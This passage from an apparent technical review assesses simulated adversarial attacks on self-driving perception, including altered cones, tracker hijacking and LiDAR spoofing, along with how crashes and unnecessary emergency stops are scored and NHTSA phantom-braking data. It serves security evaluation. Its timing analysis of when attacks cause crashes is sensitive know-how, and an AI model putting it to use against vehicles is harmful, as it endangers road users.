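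At full scale, those positions would have been 3 to 3.5 metres from the sensors. A car travelling at 30 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop, assuming a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s². The miniature test is therefore weak evidence of how the attack performs at the distances where Apollo would have had to react. In the attack's favour, the cone worked with LGSVL's sensors even though Cao and colleagues had designed it using recordings of real streets and their own rendering software.

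The alternative is perception injection, in which researchers insert modelled errors directly into the driving software. Wang and colleagues did this in the stop-sign study, randomly deleting the sign at the rates they had measured outdoors. This avoids relying on simulated images, but it treats each frame as independent. Real misses tend to occur in consecutive frames, so the method may understate an attack's effect.

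Ma and colleagues filmed a patch on the back of a real car inside and on top of a parking structure, and ran Apollo's detector and tracker on the videos. They then injected the hijacked tracker's position into Apollo after the tracking stage in LGSVL. The simulation tested how Apollo's planner and controller responded to the tracking error, but they assumed that an error measured in a parking structure would also occur at 20 or 40 km/h.

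| Part of the chain | Altered cone (Cao and colleagues) | Missed signs (Wang and colleagues) | Hijacked tracker (Ma and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Simulated | Filmed outdoors | Filmed in a parking structure |
| Detection | Runs on simulated data | Measured from the videos | Measured from the videos |
| Tracking | Runs in the simulation | Runs in the simulation | Measured from the videos |
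| Fusion with LiDAR | Runs in the simulation | Not included | Depends on where the error enters Apollo |
| Planning and control | Run in the simulation | Run in the simulation | Run in the simulation |
| Vehicle movement | Simulated | Simulated | Simulated |

Injection can also make a simulated rate easy to misread. In the parking structure, where the light was dimmer, the hijack worked in 70% of the physical tests. But in the simulation based on those conditions, the move-in attack at 20 km/h caused an unnecessary stop in all 20 runs. If the hijack had a 30% chance of failing in each run, the probability of 20 stops would be less than 1 in 1,000. The simulated rate is therefore probably how often a successful hijack causes a stop, in which case the whole attack would succeed closer to 70% of the time.

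### Would a real car crash too?

A simulated crash shows that a real car would also crash only if the attack affects real sensors as it affects simulated ones, the software responds in the same way and at the same speed, and the real car moves and brakes like the simulated one. It must also be true that nothing left out of the simulation, such as a separate emergency-braking system, would prevent the crash.

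For the sensors, the most direct evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared real and simulated stop-sign detections. The correlation averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80 across individual drives, which they consider sufficient for security research on this type of attack.

That seems reasonable for finding attacks worth investigating, but less so for estimating crash rates. A correlation of 0.75 means that one set of results accounts for only about 56% of the variation in the other. A constant difference between the two sets also wouldn't change the correlation. If the detector were always 20 percentage points less confident in the simulator, for example, the software might miss a sign there that it would detect on the road.

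In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), Fremont, Kim and colleagues compared how a whole car behaved in simulation and in reality. They ran Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL, on a virtual copy of California's GoMentum Station test track, and then in a Lincoln MKZ on the track itself. In the test, which involved no attacker, the car had to turn right while a pedestrian crossed the road, hesitated and continued.

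They simulated 1,294 versions of this situation and classed a run as unsafe if the centre of the car came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. About 2% were unsafe. They then repeated seven of the versions on the track, using a dummy as the pedestrian, and completed 23 runs. Setting up took eight people half a day.

| Result in simulation | Unsafe on the track | Safe on the track |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 5 runs | 3 runs |
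| Safe | 1 run | 14 runs |

The track run was unsafe in 62.5% of cases where the simulation was unsafe, and safe in 93.3% of cases where the simulation was safe. These results are encouraging, but there were so few runs that the 95% intervals are wide (24% to 91% and 68% to nearly 100%). Three of the paper's ten authors worked for LG, so the paper isn't an independent check of the simulator.

Only one track run ended in a collision, so the experiment gives stronger evidence that near misses carry over from simulation to the track than that crashes do. In that run, Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second, which shows that a perception failure can cause a physical collision even without an attack. Fremont and colleagues attributed four of the other unsafe runs to planning and one to prediction.

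When Fremont and colleagues recreated four track runs in LGSVL, the simulated car didn't follow the real car's path very closely. The worst deviation in each run was between 5 and 11 on a scale that combines metres and seconds, though average deviations were only about 1. The simulated car also turned more sharply, possibly because LGSVL didn't model a slight slope accurately. Other possible causes include GPS errors, sparser simulated LiDAR data and the different computers running Apollo.

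An average error of a metre may not matter when a car has plenty of room, but it could easily change the result of a test where the car only just stops in time. Real runs also varied, with the smallest distance to the pedestrian ranging from 3.4 to 14.4 metres across five track runs of the same test.

Wang and colleagues are more confident, writing that results in LGSVL can correlate highly with physical tests of the same setup. They cite two earlier papers: *Too Afraid to Drive*, whose real-car test had a person at the wheel, and a paper on attacks against lane-keeping rather than object detection. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether their attacks would affect a real driving system.

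Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which failures found in simulation carried over only partly to physical vehicles, and others in which different simulators gave different results for the same system. They distinguish false alarms, which are failures that occur only in the simulator, from false confidence, which results when the simulator misses a failure that would occur in reality. Simulation could therefore make an attack look more or less dangerous than it is.

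Few studies trace a difference in sensor data to its effect on safety. Of the 235 studies that Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed, 107 compared sensor data or perception, and 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions. Only three measured perception, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety together.

### Benign runs and small samples

Benign runs show whether the car would have crashed or stopped without the attack. Cao and colleagues' benign runs used a normal cone in the same place, so the altered shape probably caused the collisions. Ma and colleagues also found no collisions or unnecessary stops in their benign runs.

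When Cheng and colleagues tested Apollo in CARLA without any attack, it crashed in 25 of 75 highway scenarios (33%) and 99 of 132 intersection scenarios (75%). They had chosen difficult situations, so these aren't normal crash rates. But if an attack study used the same intersection scenarios and reported a 75% collision rate without also running them without the attack, the attack might have had no effect.

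Attack studies often run each condition only 10 or 20 times. A 95% exact interval gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is the rate p at which the chance of n successes in a row is 2.5%:

pⁿ = 0.025, so p = 0.025^(1/n)

For ten runs, this gives 69%, so an attack that works only about seven times in ten could still succeed in all ten runs, though this is unlikely.

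| Successful runs | Observed rate | 95% exact interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 69% to 100% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 83% to 100% |
| 100 of 100 | 100% | 96% to 100% |
| 12 of 20 | 60% | 36% to 81% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% to 31% |
| 0 of 20 | 0% | 0% to 17% |

For 0 of 10, the upper limit is 26% rather than 31% if the whole 5% error allowance goes to that side.

Small samples also make it hard to compare conditions. Suppose an attack works in 12 of 20 runs (60%) at one speed and 16 of 20 (80%) at another. If speed made no difference, chance alone would still produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time. But the difference between 0 of 20 benign runs and 12 of 20 attacked runs is too large to plausibly be chance.

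These intervals assume that the runs are independent. Simulated runs can be nearly identical, especially if the car always starts in the same place. LGSVL is deterministic, but Fremont and colleagues found differences between repeated runs, caused either by timing between LGSVL and Apollo or by Apollo itself. Wang and colleagues added variation by changing the car's starting position.

More runs make the simulated collision rate more precise without making the simulator more realistic, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out. Cao and colleagues recorded 100 collisions in 100 runs, which puts the rate above 96% for that cone, road and speed in LGSVL. If LGSVL's LiDAR data made the cone harder to detect than it would be in reality, another 1,000 runs would repeat the same error.

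### What the simulated scenes leave out

The scenes in these studies contain very little traffic. Cao and colleagues describe one car and a cone on a single-lane road. Ma and colleagues' scenes have two vehicles, the self-driving car and the one with the patch. In Wang and colleagues' tests, a car approaches a stop sign or a pedestrian. None of the three describes a vehicle following the self-driving car.

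This omission matters most for unnecessary stops. Without a vehicle behind the self-driving car, the tests can measure how often the car stops suddenly but not how often this causes a rear-end collision. Cao and colleagues note that even if emergency braking prevents a crash with the cone, a vehicle behind may fail to stop in time, but their simulation doesn't include one.

The tests also cover a narrow range of conditions. Cao and colleagues' car drove at 30 km/h, Ma and colleagues' at 20 and 40 km/h, and Wang and colleagues' at 40 to 56 km/h. Wang and colleagues ran all their simulations at noon on a sunny day. Motorway speeds, rain and darkness could change what the sensors detect and how much distance the car needs to stop.

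Simulators can handle busier scenes. Cheng and colleagues' highway scenario has six other vehicles, which follow, overtake, cut in and brake suddenly. An attack study could put one of these vehicles behind the self-driving car and record its distance and closing speed whenever the attack caused a stop.

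## Collisions and unnecessary emergency stops: definitions and measured rates

A simulator logs the true position and speed of every object many times a second. Collisions are easy to find in the log because two objects' outlines touch. Unnecessary emergency stops are harder to identify because the log records how hard the car braked but not whether it needed to. Attack studies often report a stop rate but not the rule used to count stops, so comparing their rates requires a definition of each outcome that anyone could apply to a log.

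### Scoring a collision

A run contains a collision if the self-driving car touches another vehicle, a person or a solid object. Only the first contact should count, or one crash could appear as several. The record should also include the impact speed, because impact energy grows with the square of the speed. Hitting a parked car at 30 km/h involves nine times as much energy as at 10 km/h.

It also matters which vehicle hit which. In a move-in attack, the self-driving car may brake unnecessarily and a vehicle behind may hit it. That run includes both an unnecessary emergency stop and a collision. If the log recorded only the collision, the car would seem to have missed a real obstacle when it had reacted to a false one.

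Near misses need their own category, whether a study defines them by distance, as Fremont and colleagues did, or by a low time to collision (TTC). Both are useful warning signs, but a car can have a very low TTC and still stop in time.

### Scoring an unnecessary emergency stop

An unnecessary emergency stop is hard braking to a standstill, or close to it, when nothing in the real scene requires it. Scoring a log means putting numbers on "hard", "close to" and "requires". One workable set of conditions is:

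- The car brakes at 3.5 m/s² or more for at least half a second. Pham Cong and colleagues use the same figure as their threshold for hard braking.
- Its speed falls below 5 km/h before it releases the brakes.
- When the braking starts, no real hazard in its path requires more than 1 m/s², and no traffic light, sign or other rule requires a stop.

The braking that a hazard requires is

a = Δv² / (2(g − m))

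where Δv is the closing speed, g is the true gap and m is the gap the car normally leaves when it stops. These values have to come from the simulator's own record, because the car's perception may be wrong. The thresholds are conventions, and a study could reasonably choose others, but readers can't compare two stop rates unless both studies state theirs.

Some stops fall between the limits. If a real hazard required braking at 2 m/s² and the car braked at 6 m/s², the stop was justified but too abrupt. Such stops are better counted separately as harsh stops.

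These conditions establish that a stop was unnecessary but don't identify its cause. To find the cause, researchers can compare the stop with a benign run and can also run the planner on the true object list. If the car still brakes hard when given the true list, the planner is at fault, as in Wan and colleagues' PlanFuzz tests.

Several other events look similar in a log:

| Event | What the car does | What the real scene requires | How to score it |
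|---|---|---|---|
| Justified emergency stop | Brakes hard to a standstill | A stop for a real hazard | Correct behaviour |
| Unnecessary emergency stop | Brakes hard to a standstill, or nearly | No braking, or very little | Count it |
| Phantom braking | Usually slows down without stopping | No braking | Record the speed lost |
| Minimal-risk stop | Stops after detecting a fault in itself | Nothing outside the car | Count separately, with the fault |
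| Car that never sets off | Stays where it is | Nothing prevents it from driving | Record the waiting time |

A minimal-risk stop is one the software makes on purpose because something in the car has failed. Apollo's Guardian safeguard makes stops of this kind. Such a stop may be the safest response, so it shouldn't count as a perception error. But an attack that overloads the perception software might trigger the same safeguard, and a study that discarded all minimal-risk stops would then exclude the attack's main effect. If the fault appears only in the attacked runs, the attack probably caused the stop.

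A search for hard braking won't find a car that never sets off. One example is the Apollo car that waited indefinitely at an empty junction in Wan and colleagues' tests. It failed to complete its journey, but a driver behind it would not have had to react to sudden braking.

### A plastic bag and a late stop

Suppose an empty plastic bag blows into the lane and the car brakes hard to a standstill. A detector that reports an object there is correct, but driving over the bag would do no harm. The stop counts as unnecessary because nothing in the scene requires it.

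A check that uses the true object list could easily count an unnecessary stop for a bag as justified. If the list describes the bag only as an object half a metre wide, the planner will brake for it even with perfect perception. The simulator's record therefore has to specify which objects are dangerous to hit, and someone has to decide this before the runs. Even then, the result relies on hindsight, and a cautious driver might also stop for a bag that could contain something heavy.

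The opposite problem arises when the car brakes late for a real obstacle. A car travelling at 40 km/h needs to brake at only 1.2 m/s² to stop for a pedestrian 50 metres ahead. If the software doesn't detect the pedestrian until 12 metres, the car needs to brake at 5.1 m/s², before allowing for any delay. The car would stop gently in the benign run but make an emergency stop in the attacked run. The perception error created the emergency, but the car did need to brake hard by the time it braked. The run should therefore count as late braking, or as a collision if the car hits the pedestrian, rather than as an unnecessary emergency stop.

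*Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Pham, Yang and Yang, 2024) describes a case like this without an attacker. In the four seconds before a simulated crash, Apollo detected a pedestrian in only about 45% of frames, and it planned a new path that ignored the pedestrian. Detection became reliable about half a second before the impact, and the car braked too late. A script that looked only for hard braking would have recorded an emergency stop, although the problem was the delay in braking.

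### The altered traffic cone

The clearest collision result is from Cao and colleagues' tests of the reshaped traffic cone on Apollo, where the car crashed in all 100 runs. It hit the cone at its original speed of about 30 km/h, without braking.

The result was so uniform because, according to the logs, neither the camera software nor the LiDAR software detected the cone in any frame, so fusion had nothing to combine and the tracker had no detections to start from. In earlier tests on recorded street scenes, both sensors had missed similar cones about 96% of the time at distances from 5 to 35 metres. Cao and colleagues chose that range to cover the braking distances of cars travelling at roughly 20 to 55 mph (32 to 89 km/h). The attack therefore worked throughout the stretch of road where Apollo could still have stopped, unlike the stop-sign patches that worked only at the wrong distances.

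Apollo's stops for the normal cone in the 100 benign runs were all justified, which shows why a count of stops is of little use without a record of what the scene required.

The collision rate also does not measure how much harm a collision would do. A car that hits a one-metre plastic cone may suffer only scratches, but Cao and colleagues argue that an attacker could fill the cone with granite or metal, or hide nails or broken glass behind it. Their simulation measured how often the car hit the cone but did not model the damage.

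### Braking for a false obstacle

*Adversarial Sensor Attack on LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) was an early and influential demonstration of a false stop. Its LiDAR spoofing attack made Apollo 2.5 detect a nonexistent obstacle just ahead of the car, and Apollo braked from 43 km/h to zero within one second.

That speed trace can't describe a real car. Losing 43 km/h in a second takes a deceleration of about 12 m/s², or 1.2 g, which is more than the 1 g that automatic emergency braking can reach. At 6 m/s², the car would need two seconds and about 12 metres to stop. The test used a simple simulation mode in Apollo that replays recorded sensor data and moves the car exactly as the planner intends, with no model of its brakes or tyres. The trace therefore shows that Apollo decided to make an emergency stop, but not how a vehicle would have carried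 it out. The test was also a single case study, so it gives no stop rate. In a second case, the same researchers placed a ghost in front of a car waiting at a traffic light, and the car stayed there after the light turned green, which counts as never setting off under the definitions above.

*From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* reports more recent results for cars that share sensor data. One of the participating cars is the attacker, and it sends false data that shifts another vehicle's apparent position by at most half a metre per frame. The tests were run in closed loop in CARLA. The victim used research software for detection, tracking and prediction, followed by adaptive cruise control, so the results don't show how Apollo's planner would have responded.

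In the move-in test, the attack made a vehicle in the next lane appear to enter the victim car's lane. The attack caused false braking on nine of 12 roads where the car cruised normally without it. On average, the car lost 11.7 km/h, or 52% of its speed, in one second. That is a deceleration of about 3.3 m/s², slightly below the threshold for hard braking.

The attack caused false braking on nine of 12 roads, but none of these events was an unnecessary emergency stop in the strict sense. In the worst case, the car slowed from at least 22 km/h to 6.5 km/h, just above the 5 km/h limit. In another case that the paper classes as a success, it slowed only to 18 km/h. A somewhat looser speed limit would make the worst case count as a stop if the braking was also hard enough, but the overall result would be much the same. These events are more like phantom braking, except that an attacker caused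 them.

The paper's abstract mentions unnecessary hard braking in up to 50% of scenarios, but that figure comes from a different test. The researchers replayed recorded drives and counted how often the software predicted that another vehicle would come within three metres of the victim. They treated this distance as close enough to trigger emergency braking, but no car in the recordings could react. The share reached 50% on simulated recordings but was between 7% and 11% on recordings of real traffic, where the vehicles tended to start further apart.

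In the move-out test, a stopped vehicle was slightly blocking the victim's lane, and the attack made it appear to be outside the lane. Braking was late in four of ten cases, and the time to collision (TTC) fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. At 22 km/h, a TTC of 1.5 seconds is a gap of about nine metres. With half a second of delay and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs about six metres to stop, so it could brake late and still avoid a crash. At least two cases ended in collisions, at 12.3 and 13.5 km/h. In the worst case, the car was still travelling at 22 km/h with a TTC of 0.1 seconds.

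The unsuccessful attacks failed at different stages. In one, the false vehicle seemed to enter the lane too far ahead for the cruise control to react, so the car continued at 23 km/h. In another, the real obstacle reappeared in the lane during a frame that the attacker had not altered, and the car braked in time. The attacker searched for roads on which the car would respond, but on some of those roads the car did not brake when the researchers ran the attack again. With so few cases, the 95% intervals are very wide, from 43% to 95% for false braking and from 12% to 74% for late braking.

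### *ControlLoc* and its three sets of results

*ControlLoc* is particularly useful for comparing collisions with unnecessary emergency stops because it produced both using the same tracker-hijacking technique, driving software and simulator. But published descriptions of it give several different success rates, so it is easy to quote the wrong one.

In a 2024 preprint, Ma and colleagues report 20 runs for each combination of attack, speed and lighting. The lighting matched that of the filmed tests inside the parking structure and on its roof.

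| Attack | Lighting | 20 km/h | 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-in, aiming for a stop | Inside | 100% | 90% |
| Move-in, aiming for a stop | Roof | 95% | 80% |
| Move-out, aiming for a collision | Inside | 70% | 80% |
| Move-out, aiming for a collision | Roof | 60% | 75% |

The average rate was 91.3% for unnecessary stops, 71.3% for collisions and 81.3% overall. Neither outcome occurred in the benign runs. In the table, the average collision rate was 65% at 20 km/h and 77.5% at 40 km/h, although one sentence in the text appears to give 65% as the rate at 40 km/h.

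Wang (2024), one of two joint first authors on *ControlLoc*, describes a second round of tests in the doctoral dissertation *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*. By then, the group had replaced the printed patch with a monitor and filmed from four positions, each about a metre further to the side than the last. The simulation again used 20 runs per condition at 20 and 40 km/h. Unnecessary stops occurred in 96.3% of move-in runs and collisions in 72.5% of move-out runs.

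The 2025 conference paper by Ma and colleagues gives the same two figures in its abstract, but its results section has different ones:

| Source | Speeds | Runs per condition | Collisions | Unnecessary stops | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 preprint | 20 and 40 km/h | 20 | 71.3% | 91.3% | 81.3% |
| Wang's dissertation | 20 and 40 km/h | 20 | 72.5% | 96.3% | 84.4% |
| 2025 paper, abstract | Not stated | Not stated | 72.5% | 96.3% | 84.4% (given later in the paper) |
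| 2025 paper, results section | 10 to 70 km/h | 10 | 72.1% | 82.9% | 77.5% |

The most likely explanation is that the abstract still contains the dissertation's results, while the results section describes a newer and broader experiment. The new percentages are consistent with this. If Ma and colleagues tested each attack at seven speeds (10 to 70 km/h in steps of 10) and two positions, with ten runs for each combination, there would be 140 runs per attack, and the reported rates would correspond to 101 collisions and 116 stops.

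The abstract and the results section give nearly the same collision rate, but the abstract's rate of unnecessary stops is 13 percentage points higher. The lower figure is the better one to quote for the published experiment because it covers more speeds and more varied scenes. The preprint's scenes had only two vehicles, while the newer experiment added random vehicles and pedestrians, rain and fog. Ma and colleagues again saw no collisions or unnecessary stops without the attack.

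(The number 77.5% also appears in the preprint, where it is the share of filmed attacks that hijacked the tracker. In the 2025 paper, it is the average rate of collisions and stops in the simulator.)

### Whether the rates assume a successful hijack

The simulated rates probably show how often a successful hijack leads to a collision or stop. The 20 stops in 20 runs at 20 km/h suggest this, as does the wording of both papers. In the preprint, the researchers inserted the tracker's position "after it has been hijacked", and in the 2025 paper they inserted the hijacked tracker's displacement, based on its measured speed, duration and location.

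These rates must be multiplied by the hijack's success rate to estimate how often the whole attack would work. Using the monitor, Ma and colleagues filmed five clips of each of 72 combinations of position, lighting and background. The hijack succeeded in 87% of the move-in clips and 70.5% of the move-out clips. It worked best on a cloudy day (87%), followed by sunshine (77%) and night (73%), when the screen caused glare.

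| Attack | Hijack succeeds when filmed | Outcome follows in simulation | Estimate for both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move-in, unnecessary stop | 87% | 82.9% | 72% |
| Move-out, collision | 70.5% | 72.1% | 51% |

On this estimate, the attack would cause a collision about half the time rather than almost three-quarters. The calculation assumes that the chance of a hijack doesn't depend on the car's speed and that the filmed conditions match the simulated ones. If the inserted errors already included some failed hijacks, the estimate would be too low.

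Both steps were easier for the move-in attack. The difference in the filmed tests doesn't depend on how the simulator scored a stop, so it is fairly good evidence that this technique works better for causing false stops than for causing crashes.

### Why speed affects the two attacks differently

In the first two experiments, higher speed made collisions more common and unnecessary stops less common. If the two experiments are pooled, the collision rate rises from 66% at 20 km/h to 78% at 40 km/h, and the stop rate falls from 99% to 89%. Chance would produce a fall that large only about 2% of the time. The rise in collisions is weaker evidence, because chance would produce a gap of that size about one time in six. (Wang's text gives 83.8% at 20 km/h and 85% at 40 km/h as if they were collision rates, but they are averages of both attacks.)

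Ma and colleagues attribute the pattern to timing. In a move-out attack, the car has to get dangerously close to the real obstacle before the tracking error ends, but a slow car may still be some distance away when the software detects the obstacle again. In a move-in attack, the false obstacle has to reach the car's path before the car drives past, but a fast car may pass the parked vehicle before that vehicle's tracker has moved far enough.

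A simple calculation shows how strong these effects can be. Suppose a move-out attack hides an obstacle for T seconds and the car doesn't brake during that time. When the obstacle reappears, the car needs its usual stopping distance, so it will crash if the attack began within

D = v(T + t) + v²/(2a)

of the obstacle, where t is the delay before braking and a is the deceleration. For the move-in attack, suppose the tracker needs 0.9 seconds to drift far enough into the lane, as in the earlier example of a car parked at the kerb. The attack then fails if it begins when the parked car is less than 0.9v ahead. The table uses an error of one second, a delay of half a second and braking at 6 m/s².

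| Speed | Move-out causes a crash if it begins within | Move-in fails if it begins within |
|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h | 5 m | 2.5 m |
| 20 km/h | 11 m | 5 m |
| 40 km/h | 27 m | 10 m |
| 70 km/h | 61 m | 17.5 m |

At 10 km/h, the attacker has to time a move-out attack for the last five metres, while at 70 km/h almost any point within 60 metres works. For a move-in attack, the stretch of road where it starts too late is seven times as long at 70 km/h as at 10 km/h.

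The broader experiment mostly matches this explanation. Ma and colleagues also calculated how far the tracker had to move for each attack to work. The displacement they measured in their filmed tests was large enough at almost every speed, but it was too small at 70 km/h for the parked car furthest to the side, where the tracker had to move the furthest in the least time.

At 10 km/h, success was relatively low in both move-out positions, as expected, but unexpectedly also in one of the move-in positions, possibly because the false obstacle disappeared before the slow car needed to brake. At that speed, a car covers less than six metres in two seconds, so it could still be nine metres away from an obstacle that first appeared 15 metres ahead. The stop rate may therefore be highest at moderate speeds, with attacks failing for different reasons at low and high speeds.

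The length of the error also affects the collision rate. Under Jia and colleagues' settings, a brief hijack hides the real vehicle for only about 0.3 seconds, so collisions in more than 70% of runs suggest a longer error or very little room to stop. The description of the simulation doesn't give the inserted error's duration, so it isn't clear which explains the crashes.

### How hard the car braked

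Ma and colleagues call the move-in outcome an unnecessary emergency stop, but they give no braking threshold and don't report how hard the car braked, which makes the label doubtful at low speeds. At 20 km/h, a planner that brakes only as hard as necessary reaches 3.5 m/s² only if the false obstacle appears less than 4.5 metres ahead. A passenger would notice the 2.8 m/s² needed to stop from that speed in two seconds, but it isn't hard braking under the definition above.

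Apollo may have braked harder than necessary, so some or all of these stops could still have been emergency stops. At 40 km/h, a false obstacle within about 18 metres is enough for hard braking, so the term "emergency stop" is more plausible in that case. The published rates do establish that the car stopped for an obstacle that wasn't in its path. A speed trace for each run would show how many stops were sudden enough to endanger someone behind.

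The collision rates also omit impact speed, so a car that brakes late and touches the vehicle ahead at 5 km/h counts the same as one that hits it at 40 km/h.

### Failures without an attacker

Apollo also makes perception errors when nobody is attacking it. Pham and colleagues searched for such errors in Apollo 7.0 with SimsV, a tool that repeatedly changes a scene in LGSVL by adding, removing, moving or turning pedestrians, vehicles and animals. SimsV keeps the changes that activate new parts of the detection networks or increase the number of missed obstacles. The researchers ran 1,200 five-second rounds: 300 with the camera alone, 300 with LiDAR alone and 600 with both.

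They then picked out rounds that looked dangerous, based on the number of perception errors and how close these were to the car and its route, and let those rounds continue for up to 45 seconds. The result was eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four cases in which the car ended up in the wrong place. (The paper gives a total of 11 rounds with adverse outcomes, although its cases add up to 13.)

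Eight collisions in 1,200 rounds is 0.7%, which can't be taken as Apollo's crash rate in ordinary traffic. Most rounds ended after five seconds, so the count leaves out any crashes that would have happened later, but the tool also searched for difficult scenes, which would make crashes more common. The figure can't serve as a baseline for the attack studies either, because they used different scenes.

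In one collision, Apollo turned left into a deer that it had not detected at any point in the junction. When Pham and colleagues replaced the deer with a pedestrian of normal height, Apollo did not crash. In other collisions, Apollo failed to detect a pedestrian while planning its path and then passed too close. Pham and colleagues attribute several of the failures to perception and planning together, which fits the way errors pass through the rest of the system.

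The one unnecessary stop happened when Apollo detected a non-existent obstacle directly in front of the car and braked for it. The paper doesn't report how hard the car braked, so it's unclear whether this was an emergency stop.

The ratio of eight collisions to one stop is the reverse of the pattern in *ControlLoc*, where stops were easier to cause. Part of the reason is probably that Apollo, even by itself, misses real obstacles far more often than it reports ones that don't exist, which should produce more collisions than unnecessary stops. Pham and colleagues measured precision, the share of reported obstacles that really exist, and recall, the share of real obstacles that Apollo reports. With camera and LiDAR combined, average precision fell below 50% in only 15 of 300 rounds. Median recall was 0.6, so Apollo missed at least four in ten obstacles in half of the rounds. (The paper's text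 reverses this figure and gives six in ten.) Apollo detected pedestrians in a median of 30% of frames, compared with 80% for cars.

The search method may have increased the difference. One set of 300 rounds favoured scenes with more undetected obstacles, but none favoured scenes with more false detections. A search that favoured them might have found more unnecessary stops. An attacker can also choose which error to cause, so the mix of failures in normal operation is a poor guide to the mix under attack.

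The four remaining cases fit neither definition. Apollo detected a pedestrian late and slowed down in time, but followed them instead of waiting for them to cross. As a result, the car left its planned path and entered the wrong lane, and in one case it hit the pavement.

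## Why an unnecessary emergency stop is a safety and reliability problem

A car that has braked to a standstill hasn't hit anything, so an unnecessary emergency stop can look like the harmless outcome of a perception attack. The argument that it does matter has four premises:

1. Hard braking for no visible reason can cause a following driver to hit the car.
2. It can hurt the people inside the car, even when nobody is following.
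3. A car that stays where it stopped can block traffic and emergency crews.
4. Someone can provoke such a stop at will.

Needless stops are a safety problem if they injure people, a reliability problem if they block roads, and a security problem if someone can provoke them. Simulated attacks provide almost no evidence about injuries or blocked roads. More evidence comes from real roads, including US regulators' inquiries into braking by Tesla, Cruise and Zoox cars. None of the road cases below involved an attacker, so they show what needless braking leads to but not how easily someone could cause it.

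### How much room a following driver needs

Suppose two cars are travelling at the same speed v, and the one in front brakes to a standstill at a rate a₁. The driver behind reacts after a time t and then brakes at a rate a₂. The cars avoid touching if the gap between them was at least

g = v·t + v²/(2a₂) − v²/(2a₁)

The first two terms add up to the stopping distance of the car behind, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 70 km/h, the front car brakes at 8 m/s², and the driver behind reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s². The gap then has to be 29.2 + 31.5 − 23.6, or about 37 metres. A driver following one second behind has only 19 metres and would hit the front car at a relative speed of about 49 km/h.

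The table keeps the following driver's reaction time and braking the same and varies how hard the front car brakes.

| Speed | Gap needed, front car brakes at 3.5 m/s² | At 6 m/s² | At 8 m/s² | One-second gap | Two-second gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 km/h | 9 m | 17 m | 19 m | 11 m | 22 m |
| 70 km/h | 9 m | 29 m | 37 m | 19 m | 39 m |
| 100 km/h | 9 m | 42 m | 58 m | 28 m | 56 m |

(At 3.5 m/s², the cars are closest while both are still moving at the two higher speeds, so those two figures come from comparing their positions over time instead of from the formula.)

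At 3.5 m/s², the lowest rate that counts as hard braking in the definition used for simulator logs, a one-second gap is enough at all three speeds. At 6 m/s², a one-second gap is too short at all three, and at 8 m/s² and 100 km/h, even a two-second gap is slightly too short. A stop that barely qualifies as an emergency stop is therefore much less dangerous than one with the brakes at their limit.

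The following driver's reaction time also has a large effect. When a car brakes for a real hazard, the driver behind can sometimes see the hazard too and may already be slowing down, but when the obstacle is false, the brake lights are the only warning.

### The Tesla inquiry

The largest body of road evidence suggests that needless braking is fairly harmless. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry into phantom braking in Tesla's Model 3 and Model Y from the 2021 and 2022 model years. *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), NHTSA's opening document, reports 354 complaints in nine months among an estimated 416,000 cars. The drivers had been using driver assistance features such as adaptive cruise control.

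NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring Tesla to do anything. Its closing document, *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), covers 695,000 cars and 1,182 complaints to the agency. After NHTSA added Tesla's own records and removed duplicates, the total was 25,900 incidents. NHTSA identified no collisions, injuries or deaths among them.

In a typical complaint, a car at highway speed slowed by 10 to 20 mph (16 to 32 km/h) within one to three seconds, although the driver saw no vehicle ahead in the lane that could explain it. Many drivers described sunny weather and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars did not stop completely or leave their lane. NHTSA also found that the braking did not reduce the distance to the vehicles behind enough to cause a collision.

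The problem also became much rarer. Tesla released two software updates to address it in early 2022, and NHTSA counted 45 incidents in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in 2026 up to the closing date. The agency cited a "low demonstrated hazard to drivers" as a reason for closing the inquiry. It added that the closure does not rule out a safety defect, and it reserved the right to act later.

Some of Tesla's data coincided with the company's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without radar to check the cameras' detections, a false detection would be more likely to trigger braking, though NHTSA did not establish that this was the cause.

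### Why a partial slowdown differs from a full stop

If the driver behind brakes exactly as the front car did, but t seconds later, the gap shrinks by Δv·t, where Δv is the speed the front car lost. For a loss of 15 mph (24 km/h) and a delay of 1.5 seconds, that is about 10 metres. Across the range of typical Tesla complaints, the gap shrinks by 7 to 13 metres. A driver one second behind at 110 km/h has a gap of 31 metres, so losing 10 metres still leaves a comfortable 21.

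A full stop from the same speed, copied with the same delay, would cost 46 metres, and the two cars would collide. What matters is the share of its speed that the front car loses. If the driver behind is following at a time gap T, the slowdown uses up this fraction of the gap:

(Δv/v) · (t/T)

If the front car loses two-thirds of its speed, a driver one second behind who takes 1.5 seconds to react uses up the whole gap before braking. The Tesla's slowdown of 15 mph (24 km/h) from 110 km/h is a 22% loss of speed and uses up a third of the gap.

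The same loss of speed is therefore more dangerous in slow traffic. In the simulated attack on cars that share sensor data, the victim lost only 11.7 km/h on average, but this was 52% of its speed. By the formula, that would use up 78% of a one-second gap, leaving a little over a metre. The comparison assumes drivers keep the same time gap in towns as on motorways, which they may not.

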